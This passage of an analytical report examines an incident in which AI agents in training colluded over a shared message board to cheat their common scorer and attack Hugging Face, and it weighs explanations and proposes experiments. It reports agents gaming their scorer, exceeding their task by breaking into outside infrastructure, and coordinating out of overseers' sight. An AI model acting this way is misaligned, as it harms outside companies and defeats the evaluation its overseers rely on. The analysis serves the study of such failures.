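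The other reading starts from the fact that nobody had set the attack as a goal. The attack was useful, or seemed so, to agents with hundreds of different assignments, as instrumental convergence would predict. Of the agents that joined and whose reasons Wijk and colleagues examined, two-thirds wanted credentials or infrastructure in general. Agents had also begun to cooperate before this test brought them together. In May, some agents training on unrelated tasks used the earlier board to ask one another for missing files. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time.

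The readings conflict less than they first appear to. Because the agents had a common scorer, a general cheat was valuable to all of them, which explains why they pooled their work. It doesn't explain why that work led to Hugging Face, which had no part in scoring them. A list of the agents' objectives on July 7 would have included many separate programs to break into, but no outside company. If "the same objective" must be identifiable before the run, then the agents cooperated because they had a common target, the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face because it was a common means to their separate objectives.

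Nearly all the agents ran one model, so a third possible explanation is that this model tends to join in and its copies shared that tendency. By the formula that Afrin and Shihab use for judges with correlated errors, 700 choosers with an average correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but it must be substantial, because the copies had the same training, read the same board and could see that others had already joined. GPT-5.6 Sol isn't much of an independent check, since it comes from the same company and had also learned to work with other agents.

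Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give agents a shared board but a different kind of scorer for each task, so that no single cheat would work on every task, and see whether the agents still pooled their efforts. They could also mix models from several developers. Nobody has published such a comparison. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run one on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack, and their agreement with OpenAI left out the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

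The case is also weaker evidence about mild steps than its many small messages make it seem. OpenAI had trained the main model to keep trying, let some agents reason at far greater length than its products allow, and reports that they rarely gave up on a task. An agent that searches for days for any way to pass isn't optimizing mildly, even if each message is modest.

OpenAI has since tested how often models attack infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the same instructions and software as the versions its customers use. Those instructions are also a component that all the agents share. They tell each agent to stay within bounds, which steers it away from means that the others would find useful.
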